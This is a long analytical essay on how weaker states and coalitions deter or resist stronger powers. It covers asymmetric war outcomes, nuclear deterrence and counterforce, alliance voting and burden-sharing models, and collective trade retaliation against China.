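Arreguín-Toft argues that the outcome depends on whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one targets the enemy's will to fight. The weaker side's indirect strategy is usually guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side's is what he calls barbarism, such as killing civilians or putting them in camps. If both sides use the same approach, the stronger side's advantage in resources decides the war quickly. If they use opposite approaches, the war drags on, which gives the political pressures Mack described time to take effect.

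He tested this on 197 wars between 1800 and 1998. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, and counted a side as strong if the result was at least ten times its opponent's. The stronger side won 76 per cent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63 per cent of the wars in which they used opposite approaches. Same-approach wars lasted 2.7 years on average, and opposite-approach wars lasted 4.9 years.

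The table groups the wars in his appendix by the year they began. It omits one rebellion with no recorded outcome, and the last column also omits wars whose strategies he could not identify.

| Wars that began in | Wars | Stronger side failed to win | Stronger side failed to win when both used the same approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 32 | 4 (13%) | 2 of 30 (7%) |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 15 (19%) | 11 of 62 (18%) |
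| 1900–49 | 42 | 15 (36%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| 1950–98 | 44 | 23 (52%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |

Arreguín-Toft attributes the rise in failures to a growing mismatch of strategies. After the Second World War, the major powers trained for fast armoured warfare, while rebels in many countries copied Mao Zedong's guerrilla methods. By his count, wars with opposite approaches rose from 6 per cent of the total in the first period to 22 per cent in the last. But that increase is too small to explain most of the rise in failures. If the success rates for each type of war had stayed constant, the increase would have raised the stronger side's failure rate from about 26 to 33 per cent, whereas the actual rate went from 13 to 52 per cent. Stronger sides also began to fail much more often when both sides used the same approach. Arreguín-Toft discusses two other possible causes, the spread of modern small arms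 and the growth of nationalism, which made occupied peoples more willing to die for independence.

The coding of the wars raises further doubts. Only 22 of them had opposite approaches, so reclassifying three of the weaker side's 14 successes as failures would reduce its success rate to a half. He counts bombing of civilian areas as barbarism if it continued after evidence had cast serious doubt on its effectiveness. A failing air campaign is therefore more likely to count as an indirect strategy, so it is less surprising that indirect strategies fail against a direct defence. He says in the text that he coded Vietnam as a war of opposite approaches, but the appendix lists it under the same approach. Correcting the appendix would slightly help his argument, since the weaker side would then have won 15 of 23 such wars.

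The study's measure of strength leaves out technology. It apparently counts China as the strong side in the Second Opium War, and the Arab states as the strong side in the Six-Day War of 1967, although their opponents had better weapons. Some of the victories it credits to the weaker side were therefore won by the side with better technology. It also counts stalemates, and a few successes that did not last, as failures for the stronger side. Russia lost its war in Chechnya in 1996 but regained control in a second war that began in 1999. The study treats a coalition as a single actor, so it cannot show whether weaker parties do better by combining.

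Guerrilla warfare also depends on the enemy's restraint, as Arreguín-Toft stresses, because it leaves farms, towns and families in the enemy's hands. In the Murid War of 1830–59, Russian armies could not catch Chechen fighters in the forests until they cut the forests down. In 1957 France broke the rebel organisation in Algiers, partly through torture, but the torture turned many people in France and Algeria against the war, and Algeria became independent in 1962. This backlash undid France's victory because the French government answered to voters and wanted to go on governing Algerians. A conqueror that wanted only the land, and answered to nobody at home, would have had less reason to show restraint.

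### Goliath's curse

A stronger party often wants a concession rather than a war, but its threats against much weaker opponents often fail. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) argues that reputation helps explain these failures. A state that gives in to one demand may become known for giving in, and so invite others. The stronger party can compensate for this risk by demanding less or by offering something in return, but Sechser argues that military strength makes it more likely to underestimate the risk, and so to offer too little.

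Suppose that a weak state would lose 30 units of value by fighting a war and 20 by meeting a stronger state's demand. If nothing else mattered, it would yield. But if yielding adds a 40 per cent chance of a second demand that would take another 50, its expected loss from yielding rises to 40, and it prefers to fight. The stronger state could still get its way by offering compensation worth more than 10. But if it has no plans for a second demand, it may think that the weak state sees only a 10 per cent chance of one. It then estimates the weak state's expected loss from yielding at 25 and offers nothing, which leads to a war that neither side wanted.

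Sechser's example is the crisis between the Soviet Union and Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted Finland to move its border back from Leningrad, give up some islands and lease him a naval base, and he offered a larger but less valuable area of Soviet territory in exchange. The Finns feared that these concessions would make it harder to resist the next demand. They had recently seen Czechoslovakia surrender its fortified borderlands to Germany and lose its independence within six months. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union attacked in November. Finland had to give up more land in the peace of March 1940 than Stalin had first asked for, but more than 100,000 Soviet soldiers had died, and Finland stayed independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had accepted Soviet bases in the autumn of 1939, and the Soviet Union occupied all three the following June.

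A stronger party that wants a deal has to address the weaker state's fear of later demands as well as what the present demand would take from it. Asking for something that protects the weaker state, such as a fortified border, most damages the chances of a deal because giving it up makes the next demand easier to enforce. Compensation works better if it leaves the weaker state more able to resist, and a guarantee works better if it comes from a third party that would lose if the terms were broken. Adding troops to the threat makes refusal more dangerous, but it also gives the weaker state more reason to expect another demand.

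As in the air-traffic controllers' strike, a stronger party facing many weaker ones has its own reputation to protect, so it may refuse one opponent terms that it would grant if no others were watching.

### Denial and disruption by small states

A small state would rather prevent an invasion than outlast one. *Small States Have Options Too* (Mahnken 2016) describes four kinds of strategy for prevention. The state can make an attack physically difficult, raise the attacker's costs, expose a covert campaign so that the attacker must act openly, or exploit divisions within the enemy's leadership. Mahnken thought that technology increasingly favoured the first strategy, denial, because precise anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles and drones were spreading to smaller armies. Geography still matters. Switzerland's mountains and the sea around Taiwan make them easier to defend, while the Baltic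 states have little room to retreat.

*Deterrence by Disruption* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), by the Lebanese naval officer Paul Zgheib, proposes attacking the systems that connect an enemy's weapons. To hit a target, a modern force has to find it, fix its position, track it, aim at it, fire and check the result. If each step works 95 per cent of the time, the whole sequence works 74 per cent of the time. A defender who uses decoys or jamming to cut one step to 50 per cent reduces the total to 39 per cent without destroying any ships or aircraft. Allies can also strengthen their own networks by letting one country's missiles use another's sensors, so that an attacker cannot blind them one by one. Zgheib offers arguments but no data, and a rich attacker can respond by firing more often or adding sensors.

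Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a harder test. Russia had about three and a half times Ukraine's population and four and a half times its active troops, so by Arreguín-Toft's measure it was about sixteen times as strong. Ukraine fought mostly with its regular army against Russia's, and his theory predicts that the stronger side wins such a war quickly. Russia failed to take Kyiv and withdrew from northern Ukraine within six weeks.

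The prospect of Ukrainian resistance did not prevent Russia's attack in February 2022. Javier (2023), in *Alternative Options to Strengthen Small State Deterrence*, argues that the threat of guerrilla war seldom deters a government that has decided to invade, especially an authoritarian one that can hide its losses and punish civilians. An invader can also hold only a strip of territory, which leaves guerrillas elsewhere with few targets. Javier credits Ukraine's advances in September 2022 partly to rockets with a range of 92 kilometres and longer-range missiles aimed at radars, which Ukraine lacked when the war began. He suggests that a stronger conventional force before the invasion might have deterred Russia. That is plausible but hard to test, because Russian leaders expected a short war and might not have recognised Ukraine's strength. Ukraine could have shown them its best weapons,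 but this could have made those weapons less effective in a war. Mahnken describes this dilemma, which Japan faced in 1904.

Denial worked best for Ukraine at sea. It had almost no navy left, but it sank the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet with missiles in April 2022, then attacked other ships with explosive drone boats. By the end of 2023, Russia had moved much of the fleet away from Crimea, and cargo ships were sailing to Odesa again without Russian permission. But the kinds of weapon that help a small state keep an invader out also help the invader keep what it has taken. On land, Russia was able to dig in behind minefields, and Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive recovered little territory.

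Cheap weapons can also help the stronger side. In 2020 Azerbaijan, the richer and better-armed party, used drones to destroy Armenian tanks and air defences in the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh, and won the war in 44 days. In September 2023 it took the rest of the region in about a day, and nearly all the Armenians there fled. They had expected Russia to protect them, but its peacekeepers did not intervene.

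The Houthi movement in Yemen had more success because it threatened a shipping route that its opponents wanted to use. From November 2023 it attacked ships in the Red Sea with missiles and drones, and many shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa instead. The United States and its partners shot down most of the weapons, sometimes with missiles that cost about $2 million each. After seven weeks of heavy American bombing in the spring of 2025, the United States and the Houthis agreed to stop attacking each other. The agreement did not cover Israel, and in July the Houthis sank two more merchant ships. The separate peace gave the Houthis relief from their strongest opponent and divided the stronger side.

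Ukraine's experience shows that outside support for a weaker side can be fragile. Its partners supplied much of its long-range weaponry, air defence and intelligence, but none of them sent troops to fight a nuclear-armed Russia. In March 2025, after the American and Ukrainian presidents quarrelled publicly, the United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing for about a week. It resumed both once Ukraine agreed to an American ceasefire proposal.

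## Small nuclear arsenals and deterrence by alliances

Ukraine's partners kept their own troops out of the war largely because Russia has nuclear weapons. A state far weaker than Russia can also use such weapons to deter intervention. One warhead can destroy much of a city, and missile defences let some warheads through, so a state that would lose any conventional war may still be able to threaten more damage than victory is worth. In the earlier bargaining example, protecting the whole prize by punishment alone would have taken forty-eight weaker parties, but one party with a few warheads might manage it.

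### Proportional deterrence

In the years around France's first nuclear test in 1960, the French air force general Pierre Gallois argued that a weaker state can deter a stronger one by threatening more damage than the stronger state would gain by conquering it, even if the weaker state's arsenal is smaller. Strategists call this doctrine proportional deterrence.

Suppose an attacker values France at 100 and the United States at 400, and losing one of its own cities would cost it 20. If retaliation is certain, France can deter an attack by being able to destroy six of the attacker's cities, while the United States would need to be able to destroy twenty-one. If the attacker thinks France has only an even chance of retaliating, France needs to be able to destroy eleven. These numbers do not depend on how many French cities the attacker could destroy.

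The doctrine leaves open whether the weaker state would really fire, since doing so would bring a larger strike in return on a country that might otherwise survive under occupation. The threat is most believable when the attacker means to destroy the state, because the victim then has least to lose. If the attacker wants only a border district, much less damage would outweigh its gain, but few leaders would risk their capital city to punish the loss. A small arsenal therefore deters attempts to destroy a state better than attempts to seize part of its territory.

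An arsenal can also make a weaker state a more tempting target. An opponent with no interest in the state's territory may still want to destroy missiles aimed at its own cities, and this motive grows as the weaker state builds more of them.

### France and North Korea

France has about 290 warheads, a small fraction of Russia's stockpile. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said that these warheads must inflict "damage from which they would not recover" on an adversary, according to AP's *Inside Macron's new deterrence strategy* (2026). This is a tougher standard than Gallois's, because the required damage no longer depends on what France is worth to the attacker. Macron also ordered the first increase in warheads since the early 1990s and said that France would no longer publish the number, according to Flatoff's *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation* (2026).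 His reasons included better enemy defences and possible coordination among adversaries. Better defences let fewer warheads through, so an arsenal that meets Gallois's test today could fail it later even if France is worth no more to the attacker.

Nobody has tried to conquer France since it acquired nuclear weapons, but this is weak evidence for the doctrine because West Germany and a large American army stood between France and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

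North Korea is a harder test because it faces the United States with no allied army on its soil. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* (2026) reports that it has missiles that can reach the whole continental United States. One of them, the Hwasong-17, travels by road and may carry up to four warheads. By Gallois's rule, a few such missiles should be enough to deter the United States, since it has little to gain from North Korean territory, though it would gain more by removing the missiles themselves.

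North Korea can also punish an attack without nuclear weapons. *Lost Seoul?* (Anderson and Press, 2025) examines its long-range artillery, which can shell the South Korean capital. The United States considered bombing a North Korean reactor in 1994 but held back. North Korea did not test a nuclear weapon until 2006, so the bomb cannot be the only reason for American restraint. In 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, but did not attack North Korea. The contrast fits the doctrine, although the two countries differ in other ways, including North Korea's defence treaty with China.

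### Destroying the arsenal first

A threat of retaliation requires some warheads to survive an attack. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that counterforce strikes, which target an enemy's weapons, are becoming much easier. States have protected their missiles by putting them in reinforced silos, hiding them, and building too many to hit. More accurate warheads can now destroy the silos, better sensors can find the hidden missiles, and most arsenals are smaller than during the Cold War.

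Press (2023) reports in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* that two warheads from American Minuteman III missiles had about a 79 per cent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96 per cent chance now, because the typical miss has shrunk from 183 metres to about 120. Planners used to aim no more than two warheads at each silo, since the explosion of one could destroy or deflect the next. Greater accuracy has largely removed that limit, because a warhead that explodes close enough to disturb the next one has usually destroyed the silo already.

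If two warheads have a 96 per cent chance of destroying a silo, and each succeeds or fails independently, then one warhead has an 80 per cent chance and three have a 99.2 per cent chance. The table shows the chance that at least one missile survives an attack on every silo.

| Silos | Two warheads each, 1985 | Two warheads each, today | Three warheads each, today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 34% | 8% |
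| 50 | Over 99.9% | 87% | 33% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 98% | 55% |

An attack on a hundred silos is still risky, but a state with ten has lost most of its protection. It might still deter an attack. Suppose the attacker would gain 50, and one warhead on one of its cities would mean a loss of 1,000. If the chance of retaliation is above 5 per cent, the expected loss outweighs the gain, so even the 8 per cent chance in the table would be enough to deter. But if missile defences stopped half of the surviving missiles, the chance that at least one got through would fall to 4 per cent, which is below that threshold. Press thinks improved defences are for the first time creating a real possibility of stopping the few missiles that survive.

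Greater accuracy also reduces the number of people an attack would kill. A warhead's destructive radius grows with the cube root of its explosive power, so halving the typical miss lets the attacker use a warhead one eighth as powerful. A small warhead that explodes in the air can destroy a silo with little or no fallout, and conventional missiles are starting to threaten the same targets. An attacker that expected to kill few people would have one less reason to hold back. Disarmament treaties also carry a risk for the weaker side, because equal cuts in nuclear weapons would leave the stronger side with fewer targets to hit while it kept the conventional missiles that could hit them.

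Missiles on trucks and submarines depend on concealment, which is getting harder. Radar satellites can track moving vehicles, drones can watch a base for long periods, and AI helps pick out launchers in the data. Lieber and Press mapped North Korea's roads to show how much of the network such sensors could cover. Press adds that the United States trailed all Soviet submarines during parts of the Cold War, and that Soviet leaders often did not know how vulnerable their submarines were. A state that relies on submarines alone could therefore lose its deterrent without knowing it.

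In *Article Review 88*, the political scientist Jan Ludvik (2017) accepts the trend but finds some of the evidence overstated. He points out that the submarine data are decades old, because current capabilities are secret, and that the analysis of North Korea's roads does not carry over to countries as large as Russia or China. The point about roads does not help North Korea or other small states that rely on mobile missiles, but the history he describes is more encouraging for them. Small arsenals have always been vulnerable, and stronger enemies have considered destroying them, but no crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power able to disarm it has ended in such a strike. Ludvik attributes this mostly to conventional deterrence, and partly to alliances, norms and geography. However, there were few such crises, and they took place when an attacker could be less sure of finding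 every weapon.

A small risk of losing a city may not deter a leader who expects to be attacked anyway. If she believes that the weaker state is about to fire all ten of its missiles, she may prefer to attack first and accept an 8 per cent chance that one survives. Optimists about deterrence argue that a small risk would stop any sane leader, as in the example where 5 per cent was enough, but most nuclear-armed governments seem to share the pessimists' view. Press notes that nearly all of them have insisted on forces that could certainly retaliate, and that China, long the exception, has begun to build such a force.

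The weaker side can also adapt. Lieber told Inside Science that North Korea would find countermeasures to whatever the United States developed. Press suggests that a country with advanced technology but a limited budget could combine submarines carrying nuclear cruise missiles, bombs stored under hardened aircraft shelters, and mobile missiles on land. Extra shelters would force an attacker to hit many empty ones. The attacker would face a different problem with each part of the force, and an attack on one part could warn the rest.

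France relies on submarines and aircraft to deliver its nuclear weapons. It has no land-based missiles because fixed sites would be among an enemy's first targets and it has less room for them than the United States or China, according to Defence24's *France embraces adaptive deterrence* (2026). An analyst quoted in Defence24's *Sweden exercises with French nuclear forces* (2026) points out that moving some of the aircraft to allied airfields in a crisis would make them harder to destroy. Allies can therefore help a small arsenal survive an attack, but it is less certain that the arsenal would protect them.

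### Voting to retaliate

In 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked President Kennedy whether he would sacrifice New York to save Paris and received no reply, according to Hindustan Times' *France's Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check* (2026). Gallois thought that no state would risk its own destruction for another, so each needed its own bomb. Defense Priorities (2025), which wants the United States to give up some of its commitments, claims only that a nuclear guarantee is less credible when the ally's fate is not vital to the guarantor.

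Allies could instead own the weapons jointly and vote on their use. No alliance does this. Proposals for a jointly owned NATO nuclear force came to nothing, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty now stands in the way of a new one. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, models how such a group should decide. An attacker gains B if the group does not retaliate and loses C if it does. If R is the probability of retaliation, an attack is worth (1 − R)B − RC on average. The attacker has nothing to gain by attacking, and is deterred, when

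R ≥ B/(B + C).

Suppose each of four members votes to retaliate with probability 0.8 after a real attack and 0.1 after a false alarm. The chance that all four vote to retaliate after a real attack is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. The chance that at least three do is 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴, or 82 per cent. If B equals C, deterrence requires at least a 50 per cent chance of retaliation, so the group deters the attack if it requires three votes but not if it requires all four.

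| Rule | Retaliates after a real attack | Retaliates after a false alarm | Largest gain deterred, as a multiple of the punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four votes | 41% | 0.01% | 0.7 |
| Three votes | 82% | 0.37% | 4.5 |
| Two votes | 97% | 5.2% | 36 |
| One vote | 99.8% | 34% | 624 |
| A single member decides | 80% | 10% | 4 |

Aambø compared seven ways of weighting the votes under fourteen sets of assumptions about the members' willingness and judgement. Equal votes did best on average at telling real attacks from false alarms. Letting one member decide alone did worst, because the others could not correct that member's mistakes. Aambø describes NATO's present arrangement this way. The best threshold was usually two votes out of four, which Aambø calls majority rule although it is only half.

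This ranking treats a mistaken retaliation as no worse than a failure to retaliate, which is hard to accept for nuclear weapons. With the probabilities in the table, a group that required two votes would have a 42 per cent chance of at least one mistaken strike over ten false alarms. If it required three votes, the chance would be under 4 per cent.

If the punishment is severe, a group can require more votes before it retaliates. When C is a hundred times B, a 1 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter, and a group that requires unanimity easily exceeds that if its members are as willing as those in the table. But if each of the four members would vote to retaliate with a probability of only 0.3, all four would do so 0.8 per cent of the time, which is too rare to deter. At least three would do so 8.4 per cent of the time, so a rule requiring three votes would be enough. Requiring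 unanimity also makes it easy to divide and conquer, as in the laboratory resistance games, because the attacker has to bribe or frighten only one member. If the group needs three votes and loses one member this way, the other three, each with a probability of 0.8, would still all vote to retaliate 51 per cent of the time.

These figures assume that the members vote independently, which Aambø considers highly unlikely in a real alliance, where governments share intelligence and discuss what to do. If all four members rely on the same report and vote alike half of the time, a group that requires unanimity retaliates after 60 per cent of real attacks instead of 41 per cent. The higher rate is enough to deter when B equals C, but the group also retaliates after 5 per cent of false alarms instead of 0.01 per cent, because one faulty report can mislead everyone. Extra votes protect against error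 only if the members have separate evidence. The model also leaves out time, although an incoming missile may give the group only minutes to vote.

### Paying for the common deterrent

A group that would vote to retaliate may still have built too weak a force because its members free ride. Economists can ask whether any way of sharing the burden is in the core, so that no subgroup would leave. Melin (2022), in *Core Formation in Asymmetric Deterring Groups*, a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, applies this test to deterrence. Each member i commits xᵢ units of retaliatory force, and the chance of an attack is e^(−x), where x is the group's total. The member's expected loss is

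e^(−x) × [cᵢ + rᵢ(e^(xᵢ/rᵢ) − 1)],

where cᵢ is what an attack would cost it and a higher rᵢ makes retaliation cheaper for it. Members bear the cost of retaliating only if an attack happens. Each member's commitment makes the others safer, but it does not count their safety when it decides alone.

Suppose four identical members each have c = 10 and r = 0.1. If each decides alone, the chance of an attack is 38 per cent and each expects to lose 4.22. If they choose their commitments to minimise their total loss, the chance falls to 19 per cent and each expects to lose 3.09. But a member that leaves while the other three keep cooperating expects to lose only 2.81, since it still benefits from most of their protection. Payments between members cannot solve this problem, because all four would stay only if each expected to lose no more than 2.81, or 11.25 in total, and the group's total expected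 loss is 12.35.

Melin shows that in this model no group of four or more identical members has a core, whatever the values of c and r. One dominant member can change this. Suppose the totals are the same, but one member has 85 per cent of the stake and the capacity, and the other three have 5 per cent each. The dominant member would lose 11.99 if it left, and each small member would lose 0.42. The group can divide its total loss of 12.35 so that everyone prefers to stay, with 11.50 for the dominant member and 0.28 for each of the others. Without payments, each small member would lose 0.62 under the joint plan and would leave. The dominant member compensates them because it would lose more if it had to rely mainly on itself.

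These results depend on what the remaining members do when one leaves. If the whole alliance collapsed, the member that left in the first example would lose 4.22 instead of 2.81, so it would stay. But the other three would have little reason to carry out a threat to disband, because they lose 3.61 each if they keep cooperating and 4.22 if they stop. The threat might still be believable among members who expect to deal with each other for decades. The thesis also assumes that members know each other's costs and that preparing to retaliate is free in peacetime, but nuclear forces are expensive even in peacetime.

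In *Collective Deterrence*, Wolford, Landry and Galambos (2026) model a great power and its partners, who defend the status quo without knowing each other's costs of war. When war becomes more worthwhile for the great power, deterrence improves but its partners free ride more. Whether additional partners strengthen or weaken deterrence depends on how far the great power dominates the coalition. Making existing members more capable has the opposite effect to adding members, so a coalition that would strengthen deterrence by recruiting would weaken it by arming its current members, and vice versa. The great power's dominance also determines whether the main danger is free riding or doubt about the others' willingness to fight. Presumably partners free ride when the great power can do most of the fighting itself, and worry more about each other when it cannot.

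Evidence from real alliances is mixed. The economist Mancur Olson argued that small allies exploit large ones. Lanoszka notes in *Do Allies Really Free Ride* that in 2014 most of NATO's European members spent less than 2 per cent of national income on defence, while the United States spent about 4 per cent. But American forces also had commitments in Asia and the Middle East, so the gap is not a reliable measure of free riding. Statecraft Lab (2021), summarising research by Josh Alley, reports that free riding based on economic weight is unusual in alliances, perhaps because members bargain over their contributions.

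Rivalry can reverse Olson's pattern. In a model by Niou and Zeigler, allies who distrust each other free ride less, and the weaker ones commit a larger share of their resources. Kinne and Kang, in *Free Riding, Network Effects, and Burden Sharing in Defense Cooperation Networks*, find that separate agreements between pairs of states also raise defence spending, partly because each partner can punish the other for doing too little.

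### The debate over a European deterrent

European governments now face these problems because they trust the American guarantee less. In March 2026 Macron offered them a closer link to France's arsenal, which he called "forward deterrence". Ten countries have joined: Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. They may take part in exercises and host French nuclear-armed aircraft for limited periods, and they could contribute radar, air defences and long-range conventional missiles. Denmark has ruled out French nuclear weapons on its soil, and Germany still relies on the United States (AFP, *Europe reacts to Macron's atomic offer*, 2026). French and Swedish aircraft held their first joint exercise under the plan in November, without nuclear weapons (Ruitenberg, *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise*, 2026).

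The French president alone would decide whether to fire, so the partners would have no vote like the one Aambø models. The plan protects them only if Russia believes that France might risk Paris for Warsaw. French officials say that this is easier to believe than an American promise, because France shares a continent with its partners. In Aambø's model, a 2 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter Russia if the damage from a French strike would be fifty times what Russia could gain by attacking. But Russia may not believe that the chance of a French strike over a small incursion is even 2 per cent. The three Baltic states, which are the most exposed to Russia, are not among the partners.

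France also decides for itself whether to retaliate, separately from the United States and Britain. In November 2026 the French and British governments said that anyone threatening the vital interests of either would have to reckon with both arsenals, according to SocialMag's *Dissuasion nucléaire franco-britannique* (2026), but each keeps its own command. An attacker would therefore face retaliation if any one of the three governments chose it. If each had a one-in-five chance of responding to an attack on an ally, and decided independently, the chance that at least one would respond is 49 per cent. The risk of a mistaken strike grows with each separate command in the same way. The three governments would probably influence each other, however, so their decisions would not be fully independent.

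Melin expected the European Union to cooperate less consistently than NATO because it has no dominant member like the United States. France has the EU's only nuclear weapons, but Germany has a larger economy. The French plan partly avoids the problem of sharing costs, because France keeps its own arsenal and asks its partners mainly for conventional support. France has set up a separate steering group with each partner, which may help it hold them to their promises, but partner officials have to call each other to compare what France has told them.

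It also leaves the plan dependent on one person's willingness to act. Marine Le Pen's party, which is ahead in the polls for the spring 2027 presidential election, has implicitly endorsed the plan, but it is sceptical of European commitments, and Le Pen has had warm relations with Russia. The French nuclear analyst Bruno Tertrais expects that a president from her party would make the force less credible to Russia and less reassuring to the allies.

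## Joint trade retaliation against a dominant economy

Imposing trade restrictions harms a country far less than launching a nuclear strike would, so governments use them more often and over smaller matters. A large economy has the advantage when it faces its opponents one at a time. Suppose a country with an annual output of 10,000 and one with an output of 100 stop trading, and each loses 2 while it looks for other buyers and suppliers. The small country loses 2 per cent of its output, about as much as in a recession, and the large one loses 0.02 per cent. If twenty such small countries stopped trading with the large one together, it would lose 0.4 per cent. That is only a fifth of each small country's percentage loss, but businesses in the large country would start to complain.

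*Examining China's Coercive Economic Tactics* (2023), the political scientist Victor Cha's testimony to a US congressional committee, reports that Lithuania's exports to China fell by 91 per cent after Taiwan opened a representative office there in 2021. The overall damage was limited, since China had bought only about 1 per cent of Lithuania's exports. New Zealand has more to lose. In 2022, when China was buying nearly a third of New Zealand's exports, China's ambassador warned the country not to take the relationship for granted.

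### Punishing one state to warn the rest

Punishing a small economy also hurts the large one, and a single dispute may not be worth the loss. The large economy may punish anyway to deter other states. The economist Reinhard Selten studied this problem in 1978 with the chain-store game, in which a company with shops in twenty towns faces one possible competitor in each. The same game can describe a large economy that deals with twenty small states in turn. Each state decides whether to obey or defy the large economy, which then decides whether to punish defiance.

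| What happens | Large economy gets | Small state gets |
|---|---|---|
| The state obeys | 5 | 1 |
| The state defies and the large economy accepts it | 2 | 2 |
| The state defies and the large economy punishes it | 0 | 0 |

In any one dispute, the large economy does better by accepting defiance than by punishing it. But if it accepts defiance every time, all twenty states defy it and its total payoff is 40. If it punishes the first state and the other nineteen then obey, its total payoff is 95. It could punish as many as eleven states and still get more than 40 if the last nine obeyed.

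Selten showed that a large economy can't deter a series of states by punishing those that defy it, if everyone is rational and knows everyone else's payoffs. If there are twenty states, the large economy gains nothing by punishing the last, because there are no others left to deter. The twentieth state therefore defies it whatever happened before. This means that punishing the nineteenth can't influence the twentieth, so the nineteenth defies it too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier state. Selten doubted that real people would behave this way and called the result a paradox.

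In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, found that a little doubt about a player's motives is enough for reputation to deter defiance. Suppose the small states think the large economy's leaders might be the kind who would punish defiance whatever the consequences. Ordinary leaders then have a reason to punish early defiance, so that they are mistaken for that kind. With these payoffs, a state defies only if it thinks the chance of punishment is below one half. When n states have yet to choose, the next one obeys if it puts the chance of facing leaders who would always punish above (1/2)ⁿ. If that chance is 1 per cent, the first fourteen of the twenty states obey, and defiance becomes possible only among the last six. In diplomacy nobody knows which dispute will be the last, so a reputation for punishing should be even more valuable.

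In the game, a reputation for punishing is worth 95 − 40 = 55 to the large economy. If punishing one member would still frighten the others into obeying, then to deter the punishment, the coalition would have to threaten retaliation that reduced the large economy's payoff by more than 55. But if the members trusted each other enough to keep defying the large economy, punishing one of them would gain it no obedience and leave it worse off even without retaliation.

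### Cha's collective resilience

*Collective Resilience* (Cha 2023) proposes a coalition to deter China from using trade as a weapon. States that China has coerced, or might coerce, would promise to retaliate together if it acted against any one of them. They would threaten to withhold goods that China depends on them for, even though most of them depend more on China overall. In testimony, Cha compares this to Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. He says he is not advocating a trade war, because a successful threat would not have to be carried out.

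According to Cha's testimony, China has targeted eighteen states and more than 123 companies since 2008. Cha, Ellen Kim and Andy Lim collected more than 600 cases of pressure on states, companies and individuals over three decades for the later book *China's Weaponization of Trade* (2026), according to Georgetown University's page (2026) about it.

To measure dependence, Cha used UN trade data for 2022 and looked at where China bought each kind of good. The eighteen targeted states sold it 412 goods for which it relied on them for more than 70 per cent of its imports. These were worth $46.7 billion. With the cutoff at 90 per cent, the list shrinks to 169 goods worth $12.8 billion. Cha suggested starting with a smaller group, the G7 countries and Australia:

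| Country | Goods for which China is more than 70% dependent | Value in 2022, $ billion | Share of the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 87 | 11.5 | 31% |
| Australia | 14 | 10.6 | 28% |
| Canada | 18 | 5.1 | 14% |
| Japan | 124 | 5.0 | 13% |
| France | 27 | 2.5 | 7% |
| Italy | 55 | 1.2 | 3% |
| Germany | 64 | 0.8 | 2% |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Total | 395 | 37.2 | |

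The totals vary between Cha's publications. The Bush Center's *Protection without protectionism* gives $24.9 billion for roughly the same number of goods from the same countries. Both sums are small compared with China's total imports, about $2.7 trillion in 2022, so the strength of the threat depends on how badly China needs these particular goods.

China gets more than 90 per cent of its imported silver powder, which it uses to make solar panels, from Japan. The United States and South Korea supply nearly all the rest, so if the three acted together, China would have almost nowhere else to buy it. China also gets more than 80 per cent of its imported Kentucky bluegrass seed, which it sows on football pitches, from the United States, and nearly all its imported whisky from Britain and Japan. It could easily do without the seed and whisky, even though they are hard to replace. Cha accepts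 that China could make some of the goods itself at significant cost, but his measure doesn't identify which ones because it covers only imports, not Chinese production.

The cutoff also excludes some goods that matter more. Australia supplies about two thirds of China's imported iron ore, and that supply is worth several times as much as all fourteen Australian goods on the list combined. A coalition could threaten to withhold the ore too, but Australia would lose its largest export if it carried out the threat.

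### Whether the threat would be needed, or believed

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, doubts that China's coercion has achieved enough to require joint retaliation. The United States responded by reducing its economic ties with China. He quotes the scholar Audrye Wong, who found that China had mostly achieved short-term aims, such as a legislator's silence on human rights, and that few of the countries it targeted had changed sides. *Countering Chinese Coercion* (Frederick and Shatz, 2022), a study for the RAND Corporation, also describes the coercion's success as mixed.

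Cha thinks that coercion works from Beijing's point of view. He points out that South Korea and Germany stayed silent about China's 2020 security law in Hong Kong after China had restricted a Korean company and German pork. The chain-store game supports him to some extent, because a state with a reputation for punishing seldom needs to punish. In 2018 the clothing company Gap apologised for a T-shirt with a map of China that left out Taiwan, to avoid sanctions. Lists of sanctions miss most compliance of this kind. But a government gives up much less by staying silent about human rights than by leaving an alliance, so China's success in obtaining silence does not show that it could make a government leave an alliance.

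Drezner also expects that China would test any coalition at least once, so the members could not count on deterring it without having to retaliate. He distrusts arguments that rely on "political will", and cites work by David Kang and Mark Haas on why Asian governments may lack it. Most of them want good relations with both China and the United States. In a 2022 survey of Southeast Asian elites, 43 per cent said they would choose China if they had to pick one. Many Asian governments are also not democracies and have less reason to fear China's ideology than anti-communist governments had to fear the Soviet Union's. Drezner grants that Cha's proposal relies more on Europe, which improves its odds.

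Cha expects three difficulties. Members may free ride, as they do in military alliances. Small states may fear that China will single them out, and companies may refuse to take part. He starts with the G7 and Australia partly because China cannot easily coerce economies of that size one at a time. For smaller members, he proposes a fund to compensate them for losses, and access to other members' markets when China closes its own. The group should be able to afford the compensation, since even a year's sales of the 395 goods would be small next to its public budgets. But a country like Britain, which supplies 1 per cent of the total, would still be tempted to free ride because it could leave the retaliation to others without weakening it much.

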